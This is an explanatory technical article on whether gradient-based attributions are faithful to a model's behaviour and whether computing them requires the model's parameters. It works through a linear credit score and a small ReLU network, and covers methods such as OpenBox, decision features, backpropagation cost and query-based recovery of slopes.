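# Faithfulness of gradient-based explanations and their need for access to model parameters

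## What a gradient explanation is and when it counts as faithful

A gradient explanation explains a single prediction by a machine-learning model. For each feature of the input, it gives the rate at which the model's output would rise or fall if that feature changed slightly and the others stayed the same. People usually claim that such an explanation is faithful, meaning that it agrees with what the model really does, and that computing it requires the model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine what the model computes. Companies that sell predictions usually keep their models' parameters secret, so if both claims are true, the people who receive the predictions cannot have the faithful explanation.

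Take a lender that buys its credit decisions from an outside provider. The provider's model is a function: numbers describing an applicant go in and a score comes out. The lender reaches it only through an API, the interface through which a provider accepts inputs and returns a model's outputs, and each input sent, with the output that comes back, is one query. The model turns down an applicant, who asks which features mattered. Suppose, though the lender cannot see this, that the score is

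score = 2 × income − 3 × debt

with both features in standardised units. The coefficients 2 and −3 are the parameters. The raw score is the logit, and the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−logit)) turns it into a probability of repayment; the lender approves anyone above one half. This applicant has income 1 and debt 1.5, which gives a logit of 2 − 4.5 = −2.5, a probability of about 0.08, and a refusal.

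The gradient is the list of slopes of the output, one for each feature, at a given input. For a linear score, the slopes are the coefficients, so the gradient of the logit is (2, −3) for every applicant. An extra unit of income raises the logit by 2, and an extra unit of debt lowers it by 3. If this applicant paid off one unit of debt, the logit would rise to 0.5, a probability of about 0.62, and the applicant would get the loan. Most credit models are nonlinear, so their slopes differ from one applicant to the next.

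An attribution gives each input feature a score for its importance to one prediction. A gradient explanation is an attribution computed from the gradient. Even in this small example, "importance" can mean more than one thing. Multiplying each slope by its feature's value gives (2, −4.5). This method, called Gradient × Input, divides the applicant's score among the features, whereas the gradient alone describes how the score would change if the features changed. In their survey of such methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every attribution depends on choices of this kind, and that many disagreements between methods come from those choices and are not evidence about the model.

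Results on credit data support these points. For *OpenXAI*, a benchmark of explanation methods, Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) trained a logistic regression (a linear score like the one above) on HELOC, a data set of 9,871 credit records with 23 features. They took the model's coefficients as the correct explanation. Over 1,000 test cases, the plain gradient matched the coefficients perfectly in ranking and sign, as it must, because the gradient of a linear score is its coefficients. Gradient × Input shared only about 21% of its top features with the coefficients, compared with 15% for random scores. This low overlap is due in large part to the benchmark's choice of the coefficients as the correct explanation.

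### Faithful or merely plausible

An explanation is faithful if what it states agrees with what the model does, whether or not people find it convincing. Convincingness is a separate property, called plausibility, and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue for keeping the two apart in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction about reoffending together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give that judge. The lender is in much the same position. Almost any applicant would accept "too much debt" as a reason, even if the model had relied on the applicant's postcode and the explanation was therefore false.

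Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore cannot test its faithfulness, and neither can measuring whether it helps them. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it because sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

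An explanation is usually called faithful if it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg start from this definition, then ask what a model's reasoning process is and how anyone could compare two of them. They found no standard answer in the literature. The difficulty is acute for gradients because two networks with different parameters and internal steps can compute exactly the same function, and their gradients with respect to the input are then also the same. Sarpong and Commey list this property as implementation invariance. If "reasoning" means the internal route from input to output, the input gradient does not reveal it, because the gradient is the same for every route that computes the same function.

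A definition that one can check comes from Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a report by the company Guide Labs on a language model that it trained to be explainable. Fix a family of changes, to the input for instance, and a tolerance ξ. From the attribution alone, predict how far the logit will move under each change. Then make the change, run the model, and record how far the logit did move. The attribution agrees with the model if, for the changes in the family,

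|actual change − predicted change| ≤ ξ.

They add that the test is valid only if training has prepared the model for the altered inputs. Otherwise the test measures how the model extrapolates to cases unlike those it was trained on, such as an applicant with no income and a large mortgage.

When the attribution is a gradient, the predicted change is each slope times the change in its feature, summed over the features. The lender's linear score meets the agreement condition with ξ = 0 for any change. For a nonlinear score, whether the gradient meets the condition depends on the change. Sarpong and Commey use the single-feature score 1 − e^(−5x), which rises steeply from zero and then flattens out. Suppose x is income and the applicant is at x = 1, where the slope is 5e^(−5), or about 0.034. If income falls by 0.01, the gradient predicts a drop of 0.00034 in the score, close to the real drop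 of 0.00035. If income falls to zero, the gradient predicts a drop of 0.034, but the real drop is 0.993.

Madsen and colleagues conclude that gradient methods violate the agreement condition. They argue that people typically want to know the effect of removing a feature or changing it substantially, and that a user given a model may be unable to tell whether it is close to linear over a change that large. The second point is hard to dispute, but the first will not hold for everyone. An applicant who asks what paying off a twentieth of the debt would do is asking about a small change, and nothing in the definition excludes that question.

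Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, formalised this dependence in a theorem. They showed that eight popular methods all approximate the model near one input by a linear model. The methods differ in the neighbourhood of inputs over which they fit the approximation and in how they measure the misfit. The plain gradient is the limiting case in which the neighbourhood shrinks to the input itself. If an explanation's error stays below some ε throughout one neighbourhood, there is always another neighbourhood on which its worst error is at least *d*, the distance between the model and the nearest model of the simple kind used to explain it. When a linear model explains a linear score, *d* is zero and the theorem rules nothing out. In all other cases, a claim that an explanation is faithful is incomplete unless it specifies which changes to the input it covers.

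The theorem is also weaker than it may sound, because its proof finds an input on which the explanation does badly and builds a neighbourhood that contains it, which may not matter in practice. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, judged for a particular model, task or region of the input space, since every explanation simplifies and must therefore be wrong somewhere. One measure of this degree is infidelity, which Sarpong and Commey define as the mean squared difference between predicted and actual change over a stated distribution of changes.

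### What each method needs to see

White-box access is the ability to read or compute with a model's parameters, gradients and activations (the intermediate values inside a network). Black-box access is the ability only to send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access is between the two and gives a user some of the internals. Casper and colleagues (2024) note in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that there are many degrees of grey-box access.

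The access labels are not standard. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) places logits and log-probabilities under grey-box access. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) notes that some people call it white-box access when an auditor sees the logits but not the parameters. Under the definitions above, an API that returns logits or probabilities gives only black-box access, because those are outputs. For anyone reading a provider's terms, it is safer to check which outputs the API returns than to rely on the label.

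LIME and SHAP, which need only queries to the model, are often presented as alternatives to gradients. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, queries the model on each, and fits a simple model to the outputs, usually a linear one with few terms, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The coefficients of the fitted model are the attribution. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory. A feature's score is the average change in the output when that feature joins the ones already present, taken over every order in which the features could join. Absent features take their values from a baseline, which is a reference input that represents the absence of features, or from a set of such inputs. Because the number of combinations doubles with each added feature, the general-purpose version, KernelSHAP, estimates the scores from a sample of queries.

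In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) group the common explanation methods for images by the access to the model they require. Agarwal and colleagues make the same distinction for tabular data, such as credit records, separating methods that only query the model from those that use its gradients. The table follows these groupings and adds TreeSHAP from the survey by Sarpong and Commey.

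| Method | What it works from | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient (saliency), Gradient × Input | Slopes of the output at the input itself | White-box |
| SmoothGrad | Slopes averaged over noisy copies of the input | White-box |
| Integrated Gradients | Slopes averaged along a path from a baseline to the input | White-box |
| TreeSHAP | The branches and leaves of a model made of decision trees | White-box |
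| Grad-CAM | Gradients and activations from the last layers of an image network | Grey-box |
| Occlusion | Outputs when a mask covers one part of the input at a time | Black-box |
| RISE | Outputs under many random masks | Black-box |
| LIME, KernelSHAP | Outputs on altered copies of the input | Black-box |

The white-box methods take little compute. A plain gradient needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, whereas Muzellec and colleagues say that a black-box explanation of an image usually takes hundreds or thousands of queries. Black-box methods also depend on how much information the API returns. Schneider (2024), in *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)*, notes that masking parts of an input and checking only whether the prediction changes gives a coarser and less accurate explanation than measuring how the probabilities change.

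### The claim and its two halves

In their review of earlier work in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs*, Cong, Chu and colleagues (2019) write that gradient analysis produces interpretations "faithful to the real behavior of the model to be interpreted". They add that computing the gradients requires full access to the parameters, which providers usually do not give for models behind APIs because they guard their models and training data as commercial secrets. Schneider describes the same situation for commercial generative models such as GPT-4.

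The two statements take up two sentences of a literature review, which gives no argument for them. They serve mainly to contrast gradients with LIME and similar methods, whose errors Cong and colleagues trace to two sources. The altered copies may be so far from the input that the model behaves differently there, and a simple substitute model may be unable to reproduce the original however well it is fitted. A gradient calculated from the parameters has neither problem, but this does not establish that it is faithful. Whether it is faithful is also a separate question from whether it needs the parameters.

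Wherever the output is smooth, the gradient predicts the effect of a small enough change almost by definition, so it partly meets the testable definition of faithfulness. Cong and colleagues study piecewise linear models, which follow one linear formula within each region of the input space. In these models, the gradient of the logit predicts exactly until the change crosses into another region. Faithfulness for larger changes has to be tested by experiment, and white-box access guarantees little. Muzellec and colleagues compared methods on image classifiers and found the black-box ones more faithful than the white-box ones. Their measure of faithfulness replaces pixels with a baseline value, most important first, and tracks the fall in the probability, then runs the process in reverse. The black-box methods Occlusion and RISE also compute their scores by masking pixels, so part of their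 lead may come from the choice of test. Even so, the sentence from Cong and colleagues, taken alone, would suggest the opposite result.

The usual way of computing a gradient requires the model's parameters, but the gradient can also be found without them. Implementation invariance means that the gradient depends only on the function, which an API exposes. The lender could send the refused applicant's details once as they are, once with an extra unit of income and once with an extra unit of debt. If the API returns logits of −2.5, −0.5 and −5.5, subtraction gives slopes of 2 for income and −3 for debt. OpenAPI, the method Cong and colleagues propose, recovers the equivalent information for piecewise linear models from returned probabilities, so their own paper is a counterexample to a strict reading of their claim. If the API returns only the decision, however, all three queries return "refused"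 and don't reveal the slopes.

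## Computing an exact explanation from the parameters

Anyone who holds the parameters of a network built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), a very common kind, can compute a gradient explanation that is exact across a whole region of inputs. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up together with a constant called the bias, and passes the total z through the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z). If z is positive, the unit is on and outputs z. Otherwise, it is off and outputs zero. This switching is the network's only source of nonlinearity, so once an input determines which units are on, the remaining arithmetic is linear. This is the strongest case for the claim that gradients are faithful, and a network with two hidden units (units between the input and the output) is enough to show why.

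### From an input to a linear formula

Take two features, x1 and x2, and a score that serves as the logit:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − 2·x2)

score = 3·h1 − 2·h2 + 0.5

At the input (1, 1), the total going into h1 is 1, so h1 is on and outputs 1. The total going into h2 is −1, so h2 is off and outputs 0. The score is 3.5. For as long as h1 stays on and h2 stays off, x1 + x2 − 1 can stand in for h1 and zero for h2, which leaves

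score = 3·(x1 + x2 − 1) + 0.5 = 3·x1 + 3·x2 − 2.5.

The gradient of the score is the list of coefficients, (3, 3). If x1 rises by 0.1, the gradient predicts that the score will rise by 0.3 to 3.8, and running the network at (1.1, 1) gives exactly 3.8. The agreement condition from the previous section therefore holds with a tolerance of zero for every change that leaves both units in the same state.

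At (3, 1) the same gradient predicts 9.5, but the network's score is 7.5, because h2 has switched on. With x2 held at 1, the switch happens at x1 = 2. The prediction is exact up to that point, and beyond it each unit of x1 adds 1 to the score instead of 3. The network has four linear regions in all:

| h1 | h2 | Where | Score | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 ≤ 2·x2 | 3·x1 + 3·x2 − 2.5 | (3, 3) |
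| on | on | x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 > 2·x2 | x1 + 7·x2 − 2.5 | (1, 7) |
| off | on | x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x1 > 2·x2 | −2·x1 + 4·x2 + 0.5 | (−2, 4) |
| off | off | x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x1 ≤ 2·x2 | 0.5 | (0, 0) |

At (2, 0.5) both units are on and the gradient is (1, 7). The second feature therefore outweighs the first seven to one here, while the two tie at the previous input, and both explanations are correct.

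Han and colleagues note that matching a linear model's gradients recovers its weights but not its constant, and they propose taking the constant from the model's output at the origin. In this network, that would give 0.5, which is wrong for the input (1, 1) because the origin lies in a different region. The right constant is −2.5, the score at (1, 1) minus the gradient's contribution (3.5 − 6).

The same arithmetic extends to larger networks. Let W1 be the matrix of weights into the hidden units, with rows (1, 1) and (1, −2), and let W2 be the weights into the score, (3, −2). Let D be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The gradient is the product W2·D·W1. At (1, 1), D has the diagonal (1, 0), so W2·D is (3, 0) and the gradient is (3, 3). Each further layer adds one weight matrix and one on-off matrix to the product. *Unwrapping The Black Box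 of Deep ReLU Networks* (2020) states this as a theorem for deep ReLU networks, and *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) extends it to the convolutional, recurrent and graph networks used for images, sequences and linked data.

### OpenBox

Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, turned this argument into a method called OpenBox. It runs the input through the network and records the state of every hidden unit. That list of states is the activation pattern. It then multiplies out the layers and obtains the closed form

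output = softmax(Ŵx + b̂),

where Ŵ has one row of coefficients for each class, b̂ has one constant for each class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The method covers any activation function made of straight pieces, of which ReLU, with two pieces, is the simplest.

Chu and colleagues also prove that each region is a convex polytope, a flat-sided body with no dents. While the activation pattern stays the same, the total going into each hidden unit is a linear function of the input, so the condition for a unit to be on is a linear inequality, like those in the table. The region is the set of inputs that satisfy all the inequalities. A user can check whether the gradient is exact for a particular change by running the altered input through the network and comparing its activation pattern with the original's. If the two match, both inputs are in the same polytope,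 and so is the straight line between them. The pattern is therefore the same all along that line, and the predicted change in each logit is exact.

The inequalities also help explain the output. The coefficients (3, 3) describe how the features affect it at (1, 1), and the condition x1 ≤ 2·x2 explains why that formula applies there instead of the one with coefficients (1, 7). OpenBox reports both, and calls the coefficients in the conditions "polytope boundary features".

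Chu and colleagues require explanations to be exact and consistent. An explanation is exact if it comes from a model mathematically equivalent to the network, so that it truthfully describes the network's behaviour. It is consistent if similar inputs receive similar explanations. OpenBox is exact by construction but only partly consistent. All inputs in a region share one formula, but two nearly identical inputs on opposite sides of a region's edge can receive explanations as different as (3, 3) and (1, 7).

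They tested the method on small networks trained on 28-by-28 greyscale images from the Fashion-MNIST data set. One network learned to distinguish ankle boots from bags and another coats from pullovers, each from 8,000 images. Both had ten hidden units, which allow 1,024 possible activation patterns, but only 78 occurred in the first network and 23 in the second. In a network with 22 hidden units and two input features, 266 of about 4.2 million possible patterns occurred. The number stays low because the states of units in later layers depend heavily on those in earlier layers.

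On 600 test images from each task, the probabilities from OpenBox's linear formulas equalled the network's own on every image. The probabilities from LIME's fitted models differed from the network's, slightly for boots and bags and greatly for coats and pullovers, and some fell outside the range from 0 to 1. OpenBox's match was almost guaranteed, because its formula is the network's own arithmetic rearranged. LIME's result is more informative, because it shows that a fitted linear model can be wrong even at the input it is meant to explain.

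To measure consistency, they compared each image's weights with those of its nearest neighbour. With OpenBox, the weights were identical for about half the images and differed for the rest, even though the networks were small. LIME's weights for neighbouring images were less similar throughout.

A third experiment set the pixels with the largest weights to zero and recorded how the prediction changed. Zeroing the pixels chosen by OpenBox changed the average probability more than zeroing those chosen by LIME, and it flipped more labels in both tasks. This test, however, used networks trained under a constraint that kept the weights non-negative and mostly zero. A single region contained 7,988 of the 8,000 training images in the network for boots and bags, and 7,874 in the network for coats and pullovers. These networks are almost linear on their training data, so the exact local formula probably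 still holds after changes that would move an input through many regions of an ordinary network.

### Decision features

With more than two classes, the gradient of one logit doesn't show how a feature affects that class relative to the others. Suppose that around some input, leaving out the constants, the logit of class A is 3·x1 + 3·x2 and that of class B is 2·x1 + 5·x2. Raising x2 by 0.1 raises A's logit by 0.3 and B's by 0.5. The log-odds of A against B, which is the difference between the two logits, therefore falls by 0.2, even though x2 has a positive weight in A's logit.

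Chu and colleagues took each class's row of Ŵ as the explanation for that class. Cong and colleagues, who share several authors with them, changed this a year later. They define the decision features of class c against class c′ as the difference between the two weight vectors,

D(c, c′) = W(c) − W(c′),

and the decision features of class c as the average of these differences over all the other classes. In the example, D(A, B) is (1, −2), which is also the gradient of the log-odds. The definition has an advantage beyond answering the comparative question. Adding the same vector to every class's weights changes every row of Ŵ but no probability, because softmax depends only on differences between logits. The rows therefore contain something that has no effect on the model's probabilities, whereas the decision features do not, and for that reason queries alone can recover them. When a model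 has a single logit, like the lender's, the second class in effect has a logit fixed at zero, and the plain gradient of the logit already gives the decision features.

Cong and colleagues present decision features as an alternative to gradients because, they argue, gradient weights differ between inputs in the same region even though one linear classifier handles them all. This is true of gradients of the probability, which shrink as the probability nears 0 or 1, but the gradient of a logit, or of the log-odds, is constant throughout the region.

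### Smooth models

Many networks use smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs. The slope then changes continuously, and in general no region has a single formula. The gradient ∇f(x) keeps a weaker property, which is the definition of differentiability. For a change h to the input,

f(x + h) = f(x) + ∇f(x)·h + e(h),

where the error e(h) shrinks faster than the change itself, so that e(h)/‖h‖ goes to zero as h does. In this sense the gradient is the best linear approximation to the model near x.

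The accuracy of this estimate depends on how fast the gradient changes. If the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, the error for a change h in the input is at most (β/2)·‖h‖², a bound that Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) derive in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* Halving h cuts the bound to a quarter. For the curved score 1 − e^(−5x) from the previous section, β is about 0.18 between x = 0.99 and x = 1, so the bound for that step is 0.000009, and the real error is almost as large. Between x = 0 and x = 1, β is 25 and the bound is 12.5, which is too loose to be useful because the score changes by less than 1.

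Smooth models also lack a property of ReLU networks, in which one formula both reproduces the output and predicts how it will change. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, studied language models, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, that contain smooth activations and other nonlinear steps. Multiplying the input by the ordinary Jacobian (the table of slopes of every output with respect to every input) does not reproduce such a model's output. Golden therefore froze the nonlinear factors at their values for a given text and differentiated the rest. The resulting "detached" Jacobian reproduces the output with a relative error of about one in a million, but only for that exact input, not for nearby ones.

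A linear formula can match a model's output exactly at one input and still be wrong about how the output changes when the input changes. For example, the activation function Swish(x) = x·sigmoid(x) equals 0.731 at x = 1. Holding the sigmoid fixed at its value there gives the formula 0.731·x, which matches the output exactly. If x rises to 1.1, the output rises by 0.094. The true slope at x = 1, which is 0.928, predicts a rise of 0.093, but the linear formula predicts only 0.073.

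### The 2022 theory of faithfulness

Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, asked which attributions should count as faithful when the classifier is differentiable and the features are continuous. They were dissatisfied with the usual test, which fits a simple model around the input and checks its accuracy there. In their example, a credit model has learned to give low scores to members of an ethnic group, most of whom have low incomes. A fitted model that uses income alone may match the credit model closely, and its explanation would hide the bias.

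They proposed two requirements. The first, qualitative faithfulness, is that if a feature has a positive score, a small increase in that feature must raise the probability of the class and a small decrease must lower it, with the reverse for a negative score. The gradient always meets this requirement close to the input. If the classifier is monotonic, so that each feature pushes the probability in one direction only, the gradient's signs hold everywhere. No method can provide signs that hold everywhere for other classifiers. Potyka and colleagues use the example of sigmoid(x²), which could describe a health marker that is worrying when it is either too low or too high. Its probability is 0.56 at x = −0.5, falls to 0.50 at x = 0 and rises to 0.73 at x = 1, so no single sign describes the effect of raising x from −0.5.

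Their second requirement, quantitative faithfulness, is that the scores, multiplied by the changes in the features, predict the change in probability with an error that shrinks faster than the changes do. Only the gradient satisfies this. Suppose two lists of scores both satisfy it, and a single feature changes by a small amount t. Each list predicts a change of t times the feature's score. For any ε > 0, both predictions are within (ε/2)·t of the true change once t is small enough, so the two scores for that feature differ by less than ε. Since this holds for every ε > 0, the scores are equal.

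This uniqueness result is correct, but it nearly restates the definition of a derivative. Anyone who thinks faithfulness means accurately predicting the effects of small changes must accept the gradient. Madsen and colleagues want predictions for large changes, so they have no reason to accept it. A companion result is slightly too strong. It states that, as the change shrinks, the gradient's error becomes negligible compared with that of any other attribution. With several features, however, the two errors are equal along some directions, because another attribution can predict exactly the same change there as the gradient does.

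Potyka and colleagues then tested attribution methods on three public data sets: diabetes records and measurements of banknotes and of breast tumours. They first trained logistic regressions, whose weights give the true order of the features' effects, and scored how well each method's ranking matched that order, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The gradient necessarily scored 1 on every data set. For small neural networks, which have no agreed correct ranking, they compared the other methods with the gradient.

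| Data set | LIME, logistic regression | SHAP, logistic regression | LIME, neural network | SHAP, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.976 | 0.166 | 0.905 | 0.256 |
| Banknotes | 1.000 | −0.073 | 0.837 | 0.260 |
| Breast tumours | 0.986 | 0.272 | 0.938 | 0.297 |

Their conclusion that SHAP does not capture the behaviour of these classifiers at all is stronger than the figures support. Günther and colleagues point out that for a model that adds up a separate term for each feature, as a linear logit does, a common form of SHAP returns each term minus its average over the data. In the lender's score, 2 × income − 3 × debt, an applicant with average debt gets a SHAP value of zero for debt, although the slope is −3. SHAP measures how far each feature moves an applicant's score from the average, so its ranking of the features need not match the order of the weights. The formula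 does not hold exactly when SHAP explains the probability instead of the logit, but it still makes a low correlation unsurprising. Sampling error may also have contributed. LIME did well because its local linear fit approximates the gradient.

### Where exactness runs out

In a ReLU network, the parameters also determine how far from an input the exact formula holds. The distance from the input to the nearest edge of its region is the smallest value of |z|/‖∇z‖ over all hidden units, where z is the total going into a unit and ∇z is its gradient with respect to the input. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) prove this in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*. At (1, 1) in the worked network, the distances are 1/√2 (about 0.71) for h1 and 1/√5 (about 0.45) for h2, so no change to the input shorter than 1/√5 can switch a unit. Some longer changes, such as raising x1 from 1 to 1.9,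 don't switch a unit either.

In trained networks, the distance from an input to the edge of its region can be tiny. Lee and colleagues trained an ordinary four-layer ReLU network to recognise the handwritten digits of the MNIST data set with 98% accuracy. The 10,000 test images fell into 10,000 different regions, more than were possible in the networks with ten hidden units that Chu and colleagues used for clothing. The median distance to the edge was 0.0006. The smallest single-pixel change that would cross an edge had a median of 0.0053. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is little more than one step on the usual scale of 256 grey levels. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) likewise finds that the regions of normally trained networks are too small for useful guarantees.

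A prediction that crosses an edge may still be fairly accurate, because the formula on the other side may be almost the same. But the original formula is no longer guaranteed to be exact there, so we can only find out how accurate the prediction is by testing it.

Lee and colleagues widened the regions by adding a term to the training objective that rewards distance from the edges. This raised the single-pixel figure to 0.053 with accuracy still at 98%, and to 0.16 with accuracy at 97%. In the network with 97% accuracy, some images of different digits that look alike, such as 1 and 7, shared a region and therefore an explanation. The distance also takes a lot of computation for large inputs, because it requires the gradient of every hidden unit. For colour photographs with about 270,000 input values, Lee and colleagues sampled gradients near each image instead.

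Someone who receives an explanation without such a distance can conclude much less from it. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it rules out some model behavior on other inputs that the prediction had not already ruled out. They prove that a gradient rules out nothing more when the recipient knows only that the model is differentiable. The proof takes any model that gives the same output at the explained input and changes it only inside a small ball around that input, so that its gradient there matches the reported one. The ball can be made small enough to exclude any finite set of other inputs, so the model's outputs on those inputs don't change. The same result holds for any finite number of gradients.

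The theorem concerns what a recipient can infer with certainty, so it does not show that gradients usually mislead. Gradients become informative once the recipient also knows either a limit on how fast the slopes change or that the gradient is stable around the input. A lender that has the parameters of a ReLU network could therefore tell an applicant both the slopes and the range over which they hold.

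Even inside the region, the gradient does not show how much each hidden unit contributes. At (2, 0.5) the gradient (1, 7) is the sum of (3, 3), which comes through h1, and (−2, 4), which comes through h2. The total for x1 is small because two larger effects partly cancel. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) describes a method that separates such contributions by following chosen paths of active units through the network, so that one path can show evidence for a class and another evidence against it.

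Neither the total nor its parts explain why training produced these weights. The slope on debt could be −3 because debt makes people default, because it stands in for something missing from the model's inputs, or because it happened to correlate with default in an unusual set of past loans. Of the methods Cong and colleagues review, those that address this question trace a prediction back to the training examples that most influenced it. They require the training data, which the parameters do not contain in readable form.

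## Why the computation needs the parameters

Software libraries compute gradients by backpropagation, which is also used to train neural networks. It runs the input forward through the network, stores the intermediate values, and then works backwards from the output, multiplying by the weights. Covert and Lee (2022) explain in *Propagation-based explanations* that training starts from the prediction error and finds its slope with respect to each weight. A gradient explanation instead starts from the prediction and carries the calculation back to the input features.

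### The backward pass, weight by weight

The two-unit network from the previous section shows where the computation uses each weight. Its hidden units are h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − 2·x2), and its score is 3·h1 − 2·h2 + 0.5. Backpropagation at the input (2, 0.5) goes as follows.

1. Run the input forward. The totals going into the hidden units are 1.5 and 1. Both are positive, so h1 = 1.5, h2 = 1 and the score is 3. Store the totals.
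2. Start from the score, whose slope with respect to itself is 1, and multiply by the output weights. The slope is 3 with respect to h1 and −2 with respect to h2.
3. Go back through each ReLU, multiplying by 1 if the stored total is positive and by 0 if it is not. Both units are on, so the slopes stay at 3 and −2.
4. Multiply by the weights into the hidden units and add up. For x1 this gives 3·1 + (−2)·1 = 1, and for x2 it gives 3·1 + (−2)·(−2) = 7.

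The gradient is (1, 7), as in the earlier table, and computing it used all six weights. The constant −1 affects the gradient only because it helps determine whether h1 is on, and the constant 0.5 has no effect. Steps 2 and 4 require the weights, and step 3 requires the stored totals.

The same procedure works for any function that a program builds from simple operations, as Kakade explains in *Auto-Differentiation and Computation Graphs*. The slope of the output with respect to an intermediate value is a sum over the later values that use it directly. Each term is the slope of the output with respect to the later value, multiplied by the slope of that later value with respect to the intermediate value. For a smooth activation function, the local slope replaces the 1 or 0 in step 3.

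### What a gradient costs

In a network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units each, and one output, a forward pass takes 78,400 + 10,000 + 100 = 88,500 multiplications. The backward pass takes 88,400, because at each layer it multiplies a single row of slopes by a matrix of weights. Multiplying the same matrices together starting from the input side would take about 7.9 million. Rerunning the network once for each input, with that input slightly changed, would take about 69 million.

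The reduction in computation extends far beyond this example. *The Complexity of Partial Derivatives* (Baur and Strassen, 1983) proved that finding a function's value and all its partial derivatives takes at most three times as much computation as finding the value alone, however many inputs the function has. For example, multiplying 1,000 numbers together takes 999 multiplications. Each slope is the product of the other 999 numbers, so finding the slopes one by one would take 998,000 more. A backward pass needs at most two multiplications for each one in the forward pass, or 1,998, which brings the total to at most 2,997, or three times as many as the product alone.

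Baur and Strassen counted only multiplications and divisions in which neither number is a constant. That leaves out multiplication by fixed weights, which is most of the work in a neural network. In *How to Look Inside the Black Box*, Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026) warn against comparing Baur and Strassen's constant with bounds that count every operation. Griewank (1989), in *On automatic differentiation*, put the work of computing any gradient at no more than five times that of computing the function. Bolte, Boustany and colleagues (2022), in *On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation*, proved the same factor for programs that contain ReLUs, counting every operation as one. An addition or multiplication takes one operation in the forward pass. The backward pass takes one multiplication and one addition for each of its two inputs, which makes five operations in all.

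In practice, the ratio can be even lower. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, quotes the optimisation researcher Phil Wolfe, who observed in 1982 that it is usually about 1.5. Wolfe also said that people wrongly expect computing a function of n variables and its gradient to take n + 1 times as much work as computing the function alone.

These bounds do not cover memory. The backward pass uses the intermediate values in reverse order, so the computer must either keep them all or recompute some of them. The bounds also apply to one output at a time, so the slopes of ten logits may take ten backward passes. The decision features of a class take only one backward pass, because they are the gradient of that class's logit minus the average of the other logits, which is a single number.

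### A property of the function

The slope for feature i is the limit of

[f(x + t·eᵢ) − f(x)] / t

as t shrinks to zero, where eᵢ is a change of one unit in that feature alone. Only outputs appear in this definition, which explains the gradient's implementation invariance, a property that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, require of every attribution method.

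Multiplying the two weights into h1 and its constant by 10, and dividing its output weight by 10, gives a second network that computes the same function as the worked one. The unit's value becomes ten times as large, and its weight in the score falls from 3 to 0.3. Backpropagation now multiplies 0.3 by 10 instead of 3 by 1, so the gradient is the same even though four parameters have changed. The gradient therefore depends only on the function, and the parameters are a means of computing the gradient exactly and efficiently.

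The function in question has to be the one being differentiated. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so the probabilities an API returns determine the gradient of the log-odds between two classes but not the gradient of any single logit. Cong and colleagues' statement that exact partial derivatives need the internal parameters therefore holds for single logits when an API returns probabilities, but not for the log-odds.

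For methods that build on the gradient, the property also requires everything else about the explanation to stay fixed, as *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) points out for its own version. For example, Integrated Gradients can give different attributions for the same network if two users choose different baselines.

Software can also occasionally return a value that differs from the true gradient. For example, ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) equals t everywhere, so its slope is 1. But at t = 0 both ReLUs have input 0, where software commonly sets their slope to 0, so backpropagation returns 0. For a program that simply outputs t, it returns 1. Bolte and colleagues note that such errors can occur only on a negligible set of inputs. A user can rule them out by checking that none of the stored totals is exactly zero.

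### Counting the queries

An API user gets a model's outputs but not the operations that produced them, so they can't backpropagate through those operations. Gasnikov and colleagues make the same point about third-party simulation software, where backpropagation is impossible in principle. In both cases, the user can only collect outputs and solve for the slopes.

Suppose that the model is piecewise linear and that the API returns all class probabilities. Within one linear region, Cong and colleagues write the log-odds of class c against class c′ as

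D·x + B = ln(y_c / y_c′),

where D holds the decision features, B is a constant, and y_c and y_c′ are the returned probabilities. With d input features, D has d unknown entries and B is one more. Each query supplies one equation, so it takes d + 1 suitably chosen queries to find them all. After only d queries there is always another set of slopes and a constant that fits every reply equally well.

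The number of queries needed is d + 1, regardless of the number of classes. A query to a ten-class model yields nine independent equations, compared with one for a two-class model, but each equation is for a different pair of classes with its own d + 1 unknowns. The same d + 1 queries provide enough equations to solve for every pair.

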